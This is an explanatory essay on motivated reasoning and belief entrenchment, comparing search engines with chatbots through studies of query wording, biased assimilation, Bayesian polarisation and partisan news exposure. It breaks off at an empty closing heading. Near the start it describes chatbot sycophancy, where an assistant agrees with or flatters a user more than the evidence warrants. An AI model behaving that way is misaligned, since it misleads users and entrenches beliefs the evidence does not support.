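# Do Conversational Assistants Amplify Motivated Reasoning More Than Search Engines Did?

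## What do motivated reasoning and entrenchment mean, and how are they measured?

Motivated reasoning is seeking or weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than an accurate one. Psychologists had studied it for decades, using printed arguments and invented research reports, before search engines gave people a quick way to look for material they agree with. Many people now take the same questions to chatbots, which are conversational assistants built on large language models, with or without web search. Entrenchment means that a belief becomes more extreme, more certain or harder to change after someone looks for information. The worry is that personal answers in a dialogue entrench beliefs more than a list of links does. Testing this takes some care because several different processes can produce the same apparent entrenchment.

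A woman who supports the death penalty wonders whether executions deter murder. She types "evidence death penalty deters murder" into a search engine, which is a one-sided query because its wording presumes one answer. The engine returns a page of links. She opens two from sites she likes and skips a third because its headline annoys her. Psychologists call this selective exposure, choosing agreeable sources or items over disagreeable ones. Later she asks a chatbot, "The death penalty deters murder, doesn't it?" and gets a synthesised answer, a single generated text that combines material from many sources, so she has no headlines to skip. The chatbot may tailor the text using information about her from the conversation, stored memory or a profile (personalisation). It may also agree with her, validate her or flatter her more than the evidence warrants (sycophancy). If she objects, it will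 write a new answer.

In both episodes, she words a question, receives information, weighs it, and ends up with some belief. Bias at one of these four stages may not carry over to the next. A leading question can return a balanced answer, and a person can dismiss a study and still move slightly towards its conclusion. The wording of a question does not always affect the results, either. In *Confirmation bias in search*, the psychologist Tom Stafford describes asking Google whether Sheffield was an unsafe city. The answer ranked it as the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, although it is the only major city there. When he asked whether Sheffield was a safe city, the answer placed it among the safest major cities in the UK. Readers who tried the same test reported that their answers did not differ.

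### Wanting an answer, and merely testing one

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want to be right, whatever the answer is. Experimenters create this goal by making mistakes matter more, for instance by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgements to others. Participants warned before they see the information rely less on first impressions and stereotypes. Warning them after they have read it, but before they make a judgement, has no effect.

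People with a directional goal want to reach a particular conclusion. On Kunda's account, they search memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, try to build a case that could persuade a dispassionate observer, and give up the conclusion if they fail. For example, someone who wants to believe they will succeed academically recalls past successes more readily than failures. Because people do not notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, they keep what Kunda, borrowing an earlier phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

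That limit is probably the most relevant part of the theory for chatbots. If the difficulty of building a justification limits motivated reasoning, a chatbot that writes fluent justifications on request could make it easier. But Kunda also notes that people often accept unwelcome conclusions when they meet strong arguments for them, so a chatbot that supplies good counter-arguments could reduce motivated reasoning.

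People can search one-sidedly without wanting a particular answer. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He answered yes or no to each. Someone who suspected "increasing by 2" would typically try 6, 8, 10, hear yes, try more of the same, and grow confident. The actual rule was "increasing numbers". Every triple that goes up by 2 also fits that rule, so people could discover their mistake only by trying a triple that broke the rule they suspected, such as 2, 4, 7.

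Wason took this as a desire for confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, attributed it to a general habit they called the positive test strategy: people examine cases where they expect the property to be present. They do this even when, as with a rule about triples, they have no stake in the answer. The strategy is reasonable because positive tests can refute a wrong guess. If the true rule were "three even numbers", testing 1, 3, 5 would immediately refute "increasing by 2", and if it were "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could refute that guess. The strategy fails in Wason's task because every triple that fits the narrow guess also fits the broader true rule. In a later variant, experimenters sorted triples into two named classes, DAX and MED, instead of answering yes or no. Participants ran even fewer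 negative tests than usual but solved the problem far more often, because they treated each class as a separate hypothesis and looked for examples of both.

A query like "caffeine health benefits" resembles a positive test. It may show confirmation bias, the tendency to look for or favour information that fits an existing belief, whether or not one wants that belief to be true. It does not show that the person wants caffeine to be healthy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) connects such queries to Wason's task and argues that an agreeable source can mislead even someone with no motive to reach a particular conclusion.

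### Weighing the evidence

The classic experiment on the weighing stage concerns the question the woman above was asking. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it did not. For each study, the student first read a card giving only the result and rated any change of mind on a scale from −8 to 8. The student then read a description of the method and criticisms of the study, judged how well the researchers had done it and how convincing it was, and rated the change of mind again.

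Guess and Coppock (2020) give the full results. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the anti-deterrence study, and opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. This is biased assimilation, which means judging evidence more leniently when it agrees with one's view. By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment and opponents 1.7 points further against. After reading only a study's result card, however, both groups moved towards its finding. They diverged only once they had details of the methods to criticise.

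Both halves of the experiment replicated when Guess and Coppock ran the same procedure on 118 people online in 2014, with larger self-reported shifts. They dispute the original inference because the students described their own change of mind instead of answering an attitude question before and after, and no comparison group received a different mix of evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of pro and con material, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes directly has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, say more cautiously that genuine polarisation after mixed evidence occurs but is infrequent.

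The best case for the opposite view comes from Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). They thought the materials in earlier studies had been too tepid to arouse anyone, so they took arguments on gun control and affirmative action from real interest groups. They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, and repeatedly told the students to be even-handed. In one task, students saw only the sources of sixteen arguments and could open eight. Politically knowledgeable students chose arguments from like-minded groups 70 to 75% of the time. In another task, everyone read the same eight arguments, four on each side. Students who knew a lot or felt strongly spent 25 to 50% longer on the arguments they disliked. When Taber and Lodge asked some students to list their thoughts, almost all the thoughts about arguments they disliked were attacks.

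Attitudes also moved further apart. Taber and Lodge measured them with six questions before and after participants read the arguments, then fitted a line predicting the later score from the earlier one. A slope of 1 means no change on average, and a slope above 1 means that people on each side became more extreme. The slope was 1.27 for the most knowledgeable third after they read the affirmative action arguments. The least knowledgeable participants and those with weak attitudes mostly did not shift this way. This is better evidence than self-report, but the study had no comparison group that read no arguments, so it is hard to say how much of the change the arguments caused.

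Harsh ratings of evidence are a poor guide to people's final beliefs. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes an experiment by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. They rated the research more negatively than other readers did, but still substantially raised their estimate of their own risk.

### Disagreement without a motive

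Two people can read the same evidence and still disagree, or disagree more, without either of them reasoning towards a conclusion they want. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows why. It multiplies the odds a person gave to a claim beforehand by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

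Suppose Anna thinks it 80% likely that executions deter murder, and Ben thinks it 20% likely. A source that is right two times in three reports that they do deter it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Anna's odds double from 4 to 8, raising her probability to 89%, and Ben's double from one quarter to one half, raising his to 33%. Both have updated correctly and in the same direction, but they remain 56 points apart.

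Differences in trust can widen a disagreement as well as preserve it. Two people might lean slightly in opposite directions on whether executions deter murder, then hear from two independent experts, one who reports that they do and one who reports that they don't. If each person thinks the expert on their own side is more reliable, their views can move further apart.

| | Belief before | Chance the "deters" expert is right | Chance the "does not deter" expert is right | Belief after |
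|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Ben | 40% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

For Anna, the two reports have likelihood ratios of 4 and 2/3, which together raise her odds from 1.5 to 4. Ben's ratios are the inverse, so his odds fall from 2/3 to 1/4. The same mixed evidence has tripled the gap between their probabilities, from 20 percentage points to 60, even though the calculation doesn't involve what either of them wishes were true. Their wishes may have shaped whom they came to trust in the first place, which the calculation doesn't address. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, likewise argue that the pattern Lord and colleagues reported is consistent with unbiased evaluation.

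This identification problem extends well beyond one experiment. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that it affects the field's two standard designs. In one, researchers describe identical methods as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion; in the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or a hostile party. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because the manipulation that changes the reader's motive also changes how well the information fits what they already had grounds to believe, or how far they trust the speaker. Druckman and McGrath (2018) make the same criticism of research on climate opinion in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*. They conclude that persuading someone who rejects a report out of motive requires changing the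 motive, whereas persuading someone who distrusts its authors requires a source they find credible.

Some experimental designs can avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. Tappin and colleagues gave 501 Americans sixteen political statements, each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE, which participants knew had a 2/3 probability of being right. This determines what a perfect Bayesian would conclude. More analytic participants came closer to that benchmark, whereas Taber and Lodge would have predicted more bias from sophisticated participants. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) tested whether the order of information affected people's conclusions, which it should not do for a rational learner. It made no difference whether people saw a party's endorsement before or after the reasons for a ballot proposition. Order did matter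 when people had to argue a randomly assigned side. Those arguing for a proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it, and nearly 12% more likely if they had known their side before reading.

The Association for Psychological Science, in *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, describes an experiment by Tyler Hubeny and colleagues (2026) that ruled out prior knowledge as an explanation. The researchers used a sham personality test to assign over 600 Americans to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, and team members more readily accepted claims that flattered their team. So motivation does bias judgement in some settings. Arguing seems to be one of them, which may be relevant here because people can argue with a chatbot but not with a list of links.

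### Measuring entrenchment

Most experiments on search engines and chatbots cannot isolate motive in this way. They measure what people ask and what they believe afterwards. Five measures are common, and they are easiest to define on an attitude scale from −50 (strongly against) to +50 (strongly for).

- Query balance is the share of a person's queries that presume their own side minus the share that presume the other. Six confirming, one disconfirming and three neutral queries out of ten give 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
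- Attitude change towards one's prior side is the later score minus the earlier one, with the sign flipped for people who began below zero. A positive number means deeper into one's own camp. People who start at exactly zero have no camp, and researchers have to treat them separately.
- Extremity is distance from the midpoint. It usually rises and falls with the previous measure, but someone who goes from +10 to −30 has become 20 points more extreme by changing sides, which is hardly entrenchment.
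- Certainty is how sure people say they are. It needs its own question: in Taber and Lodge's data, how strongly people felt and how extreme a position they took correlated at no more than 0.20.
- Divergence is growth in the gap between the average scores of the two camps. If the gap shrinks, the camps have converged.

None of these captures resistance to later change. For that, researchers have to come back with counter-evidence and see who moves.

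Averaging over all participants can hide opposite shifts in attitude. In the 1979 experiment, 24 supporters of capital punishment reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to it, and 24 opponents reported becoming 1.7 points less favourable. The overall mean shift was only −0.1, although the two groups reported moving 3.2 points apart. An experiment that reports only whether a tool made its users more favourable to capital punishment on average would miss this, so each person's change has to be scored relative to where that person began.

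Scoring change this way can make people seem to have moderated their views when they haven't. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever they read in between, and those already at the end of the scale can't give a more extreme answer. These effects matter little if they apply equally to two comparable groups, which is the main reason to put search and chatbot users in the same experiment.

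To show that chatbots amplify entrenchment more than search does, researchers need to randomly assign people from the same population to one tool or the other and have them ask about the same topics. Random assignment matters because people who choose chatbots may differ from people who choose search in trust, knowledge or temperament. Researchers can then take the average change towards one's prior side among chatbot users and subtract the same average among search users. If search users move 2 points towards their prior side and chatbot users move 5, the chatbot adds 3 points. But if search users move 6 points away from their prior side and chatbot users move only 2 points away, the difference is a positive 4 even though neither group has become more entrenched on average. A third group that looks nothing up helps distinguish these cases. The two tools also usually deliver different facts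 as well as a different format, so researchers would need to give both groups the same information to attribute the difference to dialogue itself.

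## How far did people use search engines to confirm their beliefs?

People's beliefs affect the queries they type into search engines, but only modestly. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this, with 9,906 participants in total. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as the health effects of caffeine and the future of crime rates, then wrote the Google query they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated each query from 1 to 7 according to which side it favoured. Only 9 to 34% of queries were one-sided, depending on the topic, even though Leung and Urminsky counted a query as one-sided if its rating differed at all from the midpoint.

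On all six topics, people's queries tended to lean toward what they already believed, but the correlation between belief and query direction was at most 0.24 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It reached 0.34 when another 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Beliefs therefore accounted for between about 2% and 12% of the variation in query direction (the square of the correlation).

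Queries that people type outside experiments look similar. Leung and Urminsky collected the 73 most common Google queries about caffeine, each with at least 1,000 searches a month, and raters judged 26% of them one-sided.

### What a one-sided query did to beliefs

To test whether the wording of a query affected people's opinions, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 participants to google one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their opinions. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have started with similar beliefs on average. On all six topics, each group ended up leaning towards the view it had googled.

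The table's last column gives the size of that difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. The other two columns come from the earlier study, in which people wrote their own queries.

| Topic | One-sided queries | Correlation of belief with query | Effect of opposite queries on belief (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
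| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Impact of nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Economic impact of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Social impact of bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

People assigned to search for caffeine's benefits rated it 5.06 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.51 for those who searched for its risks and 4.43 for those who searched for both. The search phrases themselves might have hinted at an answer, so Leung and Urminsky gave the same three phrases to another 251 people but showed everyone identical, balanced results. The three groups' beliefs did not differ, which suggests that the information Google returned caused the earlier difference. When people were shown ChatGPT's answers instead, their beliefs also shifted towards the side their question favoured.

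The effect extended to a small real-life choice. The researchers had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then let them pick an energy drink to take home, with or without caffeine. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

One of the published effect sizes is wrong, and by a lot. In this experiment, 674 people named a food or drink and typed their own query into what they thought was a new search engine. Whatever they typed, the engine returned Google's results for either the health benefits or the health risks of that food. Average beliefs were 4.30 in the benefits group and 3.62 in the risks group, and Leung and Urminsky give d as 1.97, which would be enormous. But they also report a t statistic of 4.51 with 672 degrees of freedom. For two groups of about equal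 size, d is roughly twice t divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom:

d ≈ 2 × 4.51 / √672 ≈ 0.35

The printed 1.97 looks like the standard deviation, since 0.68 (the gap between the averages) divided by 1.97 is also 0.35. The same check on the paper's caffeine comparisons reproduces the printed values, so the error seems to be isolated. The error matters because this experiment is closer to ordinary searching than the ones with assigned topics, and its effect turns out to be fairly small.

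### How much of a belief's persistence came from the query

Assigning people opposite queries shows what effect one-sided wording can have, but not how much effect ordinary wording has, because most people don't type one-sided queries and those who do don't always favour their own side. To test the effect of people's own queries, Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people to rate their beliefs about caffeine and write a query. Half then googled their own query, while the other half googled "caffeine health benefits and risks". Everyone then rated their beliefs again.

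The weight of the earlier belief in predicting the later one measures how much beliefs persist. A weight of 1 means the expected gap between two people's beliefs stays the same, and a weight of 0.5 means it halves. Leung and Urminsky report a weight of 0.64 for people who used their own queries and 0.55 for people who used the broad query.

Those two numbers, 0.64 and 0.55, differ by 0.09, but the paper's direct test of the difference gives 0.14. This is probably because the 0.64 excludes the part of the effect that came through the wording of the query, which Leung and Urminsky estimate separately at 0.045. Adding that part back gives about 0.69, which is 0.14 more than 0.55. The degrees of freedom are also consistent with this explanation.

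On either reading, most of the persistence remained when everyone used the same query. Suppose two people start four points apart on caffeine. They would end up about 2.7 points apart after their own searches and about 2.2 after the broad search, so replacing their queries closes the gap by an extra half a point. The estimate is also imprecise. Its p-value is 0.029, so a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the query had no effect.

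Selective exposure and biased assimilation may both help explain the other 80%, but people may also have had good reasons for their earlier views. Someone who has drunk coffee for thirty years without trouble has some evidence of her own, and one page of search results needn't override it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

It also doesn't show that search entrenched anyone's belief. A weight below 1 means that people who began on opposite sides tended to end up closer together, even when they chose their own search terms. Some of that convergence is probably just extreme answers drifting towards the middle, but we can't tell how much without a group that did no searching. Leung and Urminsky use "narrow search effect" to mean that people update their beliefs less than they would after seeing broader results, which is a weaker claim than saying they become more extreme.

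### Whether people meant to confirm anything

Few people said they had set out to confirm a belief. In the study where 713 people chose a food or drink and wrote a query about it, 8% gave that as a reason for their wording. Leaving them out lowered the correlation between belief and query only from 0.34 to 0.31. In the experiment with the disguised search engine, 11% said they had set out to confirm a belief.

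Self-reports can't show whether people worded their queries to reach a conclusion they wanted, because people may not know why they chose their words. Someone reasoning towards a welcome conclusion would sincerely deny it, given Kunda's illusion of objectivity. But the positive test strategy would lead people to type the same queries even if they didn't want the belief to be true. Someone who has heard that caffeine raises blood pressure may type "caffeine blood pressure" while hoping that it's false.

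The choice of topic also matters. Leung and Urminsky used caffeine in several experiments partly because people's views about it can change, and they accept that motivated reasoning may play a larger part on politically divided topics. Their political example offers some support for this. In the weeks after the 2020 US presidential election, Google users in states that voted more Republican searched more for "Trump won" or "Trump win" relative to the same phrases about Biden, with a correlation of 0.53. But this correlation is between state averages, and such correlations are often much higher than those between individuals. People in Republican states had probably also heard more claims that Trump had won, and some of them may have been searching to check those claims.

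Most one-sided querying therefore looks unintended, at least on everyday topics. It could still be motivated, however. To rule that out, researchers would have to change what people wanted to be true and see whether their queries changed.

### What people open, and what comes first

Early evidence on the later stages of a search came from *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), in which Ryen White of Microsoft studied health questions, mainly those with a yes-or-no answer. He combined a survey, human ratings of search results and a large set of search logs, and found that both searchers and the engine's results favoured "yes". This differs from confirmation bias because it supports people who expect "yes" but pulls people who expect "no" away from their belief.

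White's follow-up, *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* (2014), measured beliefs before and after a search. Earlier beliefs affected how people searched, and searching changed those beliefs only slightly. White also warned of a feedback loop. Search engines use clicks to rank results, so if many people click results that match a shared belief, the engine may rank those results higher for everyone. He and Eric Horvitz then studied beliefs about whether medical treatments work, using Cochrane systematic reviews as the correct answers. Their paper, *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search* (2015), reports evidence of confirmation bias and of anchoring, which means starting from one's first estimate and adjusting it too little.

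Researchers can't easily tell from search logs how much people's clicks reflect their own preferences and how much they reflect what the engine offered. Suzuki and Yamamoto (2021), in *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, addressed this by controlling the results. They asked 275 people in Japan whether genetically modified food was safe, then showed those with a view material supporting that view, including a two-minute video. Everyone got the same 30 search results, which alternated between pages described as "safe" and "dangerous", and nobody could change the query.

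On average, people who thought the food was dangerous opened about as many "safe" pages (3.0) as "dangerous" ones (2.8). Among them, only those who rated their ability to find and judge online health information as low showed selective exposure. They opened fewer "safe" pages than neutral participants, spent less time on the results list and stayed nearer the top. Those who rated their ability highly did the reverse and opened more pages that disagreed with them. Suzuki and Yamamoto found no sign of selective exposure among people who thought the food was safe, but only 31 participants held that view. Many of the "safe" pages came from government bodies, so people may have opened them because they trusted the source.

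These clicks had no detectable effect on how far beliefs moved. On a five-point scale, people who thought the food dangerous moved an average of 0.39 towards "safe", and people who thought it safe moved 0.35 towards "dangerous". Neither change differed reliably from that of the neutral group, and drift towards the middle of the scale could explain both, but there was no sign that the two sides moved apart.

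The order of results seems to matter more, at least for people who haven't made up their minds. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson named this the search engine manipulation effect in 2015, after five experiments with 4,556 people in the US and India. They gave undecided voters a mock search engine that placed pages favouring one candidate at the top. According to a later paper in the same series, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, this ranking shifted the preferences of 20 to 80% of undecided voters.

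These percentages are easy to misread. In a replication, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) ran three experiments on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of sexual orientation. They admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic. Everyone in an experiment could reach the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. Of the 246 people who saw a slanted order in the artificial intelligence experiment, 124 favoured the promoted side beforehand and 155 did afterwards. Epstein and Li correctly report this as a 25% increase, but it amounts to about 13 more people in every hundred. Their other two figures, 30.9% and 17.8%, amount to about 15 and 10 more in every hundred.

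The replication is less independent than its date suggests, because Epstein led both projects and collected the new data in 2016. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), which he wrote with other colleagues, also found that slanted rankings increased support for the favoured candidate, by 44.1%. Some participants also saw a box above the links that gave a single direct answer. They opened fewer results, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25, but their support rose only slightly more, by 48.7%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

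These experiments used people without firm views, so they measure persuasion and provide little evidence about entrenchment. They do help explain why query wording has an effect. A one-sided query changes which pages come first, and people without strong opinions tend to agree with those pages.

### Searching to check a claim

Schools, governments and social media companies often advise people to search online when a news story looks doubtful. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested that advice in five US experiments between late 2019 and late 2021. In four, they sent participants popular news articles within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers rated the articles at about the same time, and the researchers used the most common verdict. They compared participants' judgements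 with and without encouragement to search.

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment. The increase was 5.7 percentage points in the first, which randomly assigned people to search or not, and 10.7 points in the last, which required one group to use Google. The other three experiments asked people to judge an article before and after searching, and found increases of 6.6 to 7.1 points, but they are weaker evidence because they had no group that reconsidered the article without searching. The fact-checkers also disagreed fairly often about which articles were false, though the two randomised experiments compare groups judging the same articles.

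In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false switched to calling it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false. The people who switched to true abandoned their earlier judgement because of what they found, so this is not mainly a case of people confirming what they already thought.

In the last experiment, a browser extension recorded the results Google showed. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they searched about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. However, people were not randomly assigned their search results, so those who got unreliable ones may have been easier to mislead for other reasons.

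The wording of queries affected which sites people saw. In about 9% of queries, people simply pasted in the article's headline or web address. Of these queries, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches with "famine" but without "engineered" before it did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so searching for it mostly returns other sites that repeat the story. Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline. There was only weak evidence for the pattern confirmation bias would suggest, in which people whose politics matched the article's slant saw more unreliable sites.

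Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 points in the last. The gain was larger when a true story came from a little-trusted outlet, presumably because readers found other outlets reporting it. People seem to believe a claim more when they find it repeated elsewhere, which is sensible unless the reports are copied from one another, when the repetition is misleading.

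Other experiments have found that searching corrects false beliefs. Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?*, studied a false rumour in Japan that more than 20% of welfare recipients are Zainichi Koreans, long-term residents of Korean nationality. The true figure is about 1.7%. They randomly assigned people to search for up to ten minutes, either to find out whether the rumour was true or to look up something unrelated. Of those who looked up the rumour, 26% believed it, compared with 38% of the other group.

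The search corrected belief most among people who felt coldly towards South Korea, the group in which confirmation bias should have prevented a correction. Their belief was an estimated 50% without the search and 26% with it. Among people with warmer feelings, belief was 23% without the search and 25% with it, which is no real difference, so the two groups were almost the same after searching.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tried to create a directional goal in a second experiment with 2,189 people. They told some to look for information that was "as agreeable as possible" and others to look for accurate information whatever their own opinion. Belief in the rumour fell by 15 points among those seeking agreeable information and by 10 points among those seeking accuracy. If the instruction worked, this looks like strong evidence that people can't easily reach the conclusion they want by searching.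 But the instruction may have failed, because someone told to find agreeable information might look for a page that seems sensible. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no established way to induce this kind of goal.

People who looked up the rumour also ended up feeling slightly colder towards Zainichi Koreans, by about 3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, even though fewer of them believed it. They had probably read a lot of hostile material before finding the correct figure.

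In a smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online than before. The study had no comparison group, so some of the drop may have come from having more time to think.

These findings are compatible with those of Aslett and colleagues if the outcome depends mostly on what the search engine returns. Official statistics contradict the Japanese rumour, and most participants named neutral, factual sites as the most informative they had found, whereas a new false article may have no rebuttal yet. But newness can't fully explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues found nearly the same increase in belief three to six months after publication. They also tested at least 30 false articles, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues tested one rumour, so the American results are probably a better guide to what happens when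 people check viral news. Political sympathy made little visible difference in either country. In Japan, the people most inclined to believe the rumour corrected their beliefs most, and in the US, unreliable results misled readers about equally whether or not an article suited their politics.

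## Did one-sided news consumption entrench beliefs?

People can keep the same news habits for decades, so if agreeable information entrenches beliefs, the effect should be clearer after years of partisan news than after a single slanted search. The popular worry about online news combines three claims, and the evidence differs for each. The first is that algorithms mostly show people news they agree with, which the activist Eli Pariser in 2011 called a filter bubble. The second is that people choose such news themselves and end up in an echo chamber. The third is that this news changes what they believe.

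People could watch one-sided news without it entrenching their beliefs. For example, someone who has always voted Republican might watch Fox News every evening and hold the same views she would have held without it.

### Who did the slanting

*Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016), an early large study of browsing, supported parts of both sides of the debate. It covered three months of browsing in 2013 by about 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. The researchers scored each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican, then calculated how far apart two randomly chosen people's typical outlets were. The distance was 0.11, the same as between ABC News (0.48) and Fox News (0.59).

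People who reached articles through search engines were further apart than people who went straight to a news site, especially for opinion pieces, where the distances were 0.20 and 0.13. But search users also read more from the side they disagreed with. Both can be true because most people who browse directly keep returning to one or two mainstream outlets, while a search can lead to partisan outlets on either side. Even so, opposing outlets supplied less than 5% of the partisan articles read by people away from the political centre.

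Flaxman and colleagues had records of what people opened but not of what the search engine offered them, so they couldn't tell whether search readers were further apart because of personalised results, the wording of their queries or their choice of links.

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to save the results Google showed volunteers during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. Their study, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, appeared in *Nature* in 2023. They scored news sites from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did), and compared the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats at three points.

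| | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites people opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap in what people visited was more than three times the gap in what Google showed them, but it was still modest. In 2020 it was about the distance between Fox News and Breitbart, which is further to the right. Some of the small gap in Google's results came from differences in people's queries and ages, leaving little that personalisation could explain. After the researchers accounted for queries, strong Republicans still opened more right-leaning sites than independents did, but strong Democrats did not consistently differ from independents in this way.

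The study's results pages came from only 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020, all of whom had agreed to be tracked, and scoring whole sites misses differences between articles on the same site. But its findings are consistent with another browsing study, *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022), which found that visitors who reached a news site through Google Search were more politically mixed than those who arrived by other routes. The filter bubble hypothesis looks mostly wrong, at least for Google.

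The share of people who choose one-sided news is less settled. Guess (2021), in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, compared the slant of Democrats' and Republicans' online media diets. The two groups' distributions overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and roughly 50% in 2016, where 100% would mean identical distributions. A small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of visits to slanted sites. But *Partisan Enclaves and Information Bazaars*, on the Journal of Politics blog, examined the daily browsing of about a thousand adults during the 2016 election and found that their news reading was far more partisan than earlier studies had implied.

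Studies of online news also leave out television. A 2025 study by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, as summarised by PoliSciData, found that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Few viewers who share a channel's politics also watch the other side's channels. So a minority of people are in echo chambers, mostly by choice.

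### Changing what people saw

In the largest test of the third claim, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured what American adults saw on Facebook in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

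For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers then made like-minded sources less prominent in the feeds of a random half of their participants. The final sample had 23,377 people. Like-minded content made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other). They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. None of their 272 estimates for subgroups, including people who had started with the most like-minded feeds, was statistically significant. Meta, which owns Facebook, took part in the research but could not block publication.

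In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative outlets, which added those outlets' posts to their feeds. The offers changed which news sites people visited, and news from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party. But Levy found no evidence that the outlets' slant changed users' political opinions.

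His experiment also provides the best evidence here for a filter bubble. Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets even when they had subscribed to those outlets. In an example from the American Economic Association, a liberal who followed Fox News would see fewer posts from it than a liberal who followed MSNBC would see from MSNBC. A cable company, by contrast, doesn't cut Fox programmes for viewers who prefer MSNBC.

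In an earlier and much stronger intervention, Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and offered 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN during September 2020. The viewers had reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week beforehand, and 92% were Republicans, according to Columbia Journalism Review (2022). The paid group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week and took regular quizzes to check their attention.

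The participants were committed partisans two months before an election, yet some of their beliefs and attitudes shifted by 6 to 7 percentage points relative to the group that carried on as usual, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. Such a shift would be unlikely if motivated reasoning made people impervious to opposing news. Their party identification didn't change, however, and many of the effects later faded.

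The experiment shows that watching one-sided news hadn't made these Fox viewers unable to learn from the other side. It can't show that Fox had entrenched their beliefs or that CNN partly reversed this, because CNN might have persuaded them just as much if they had watched no news for the previous ten years.

### Why the results differ

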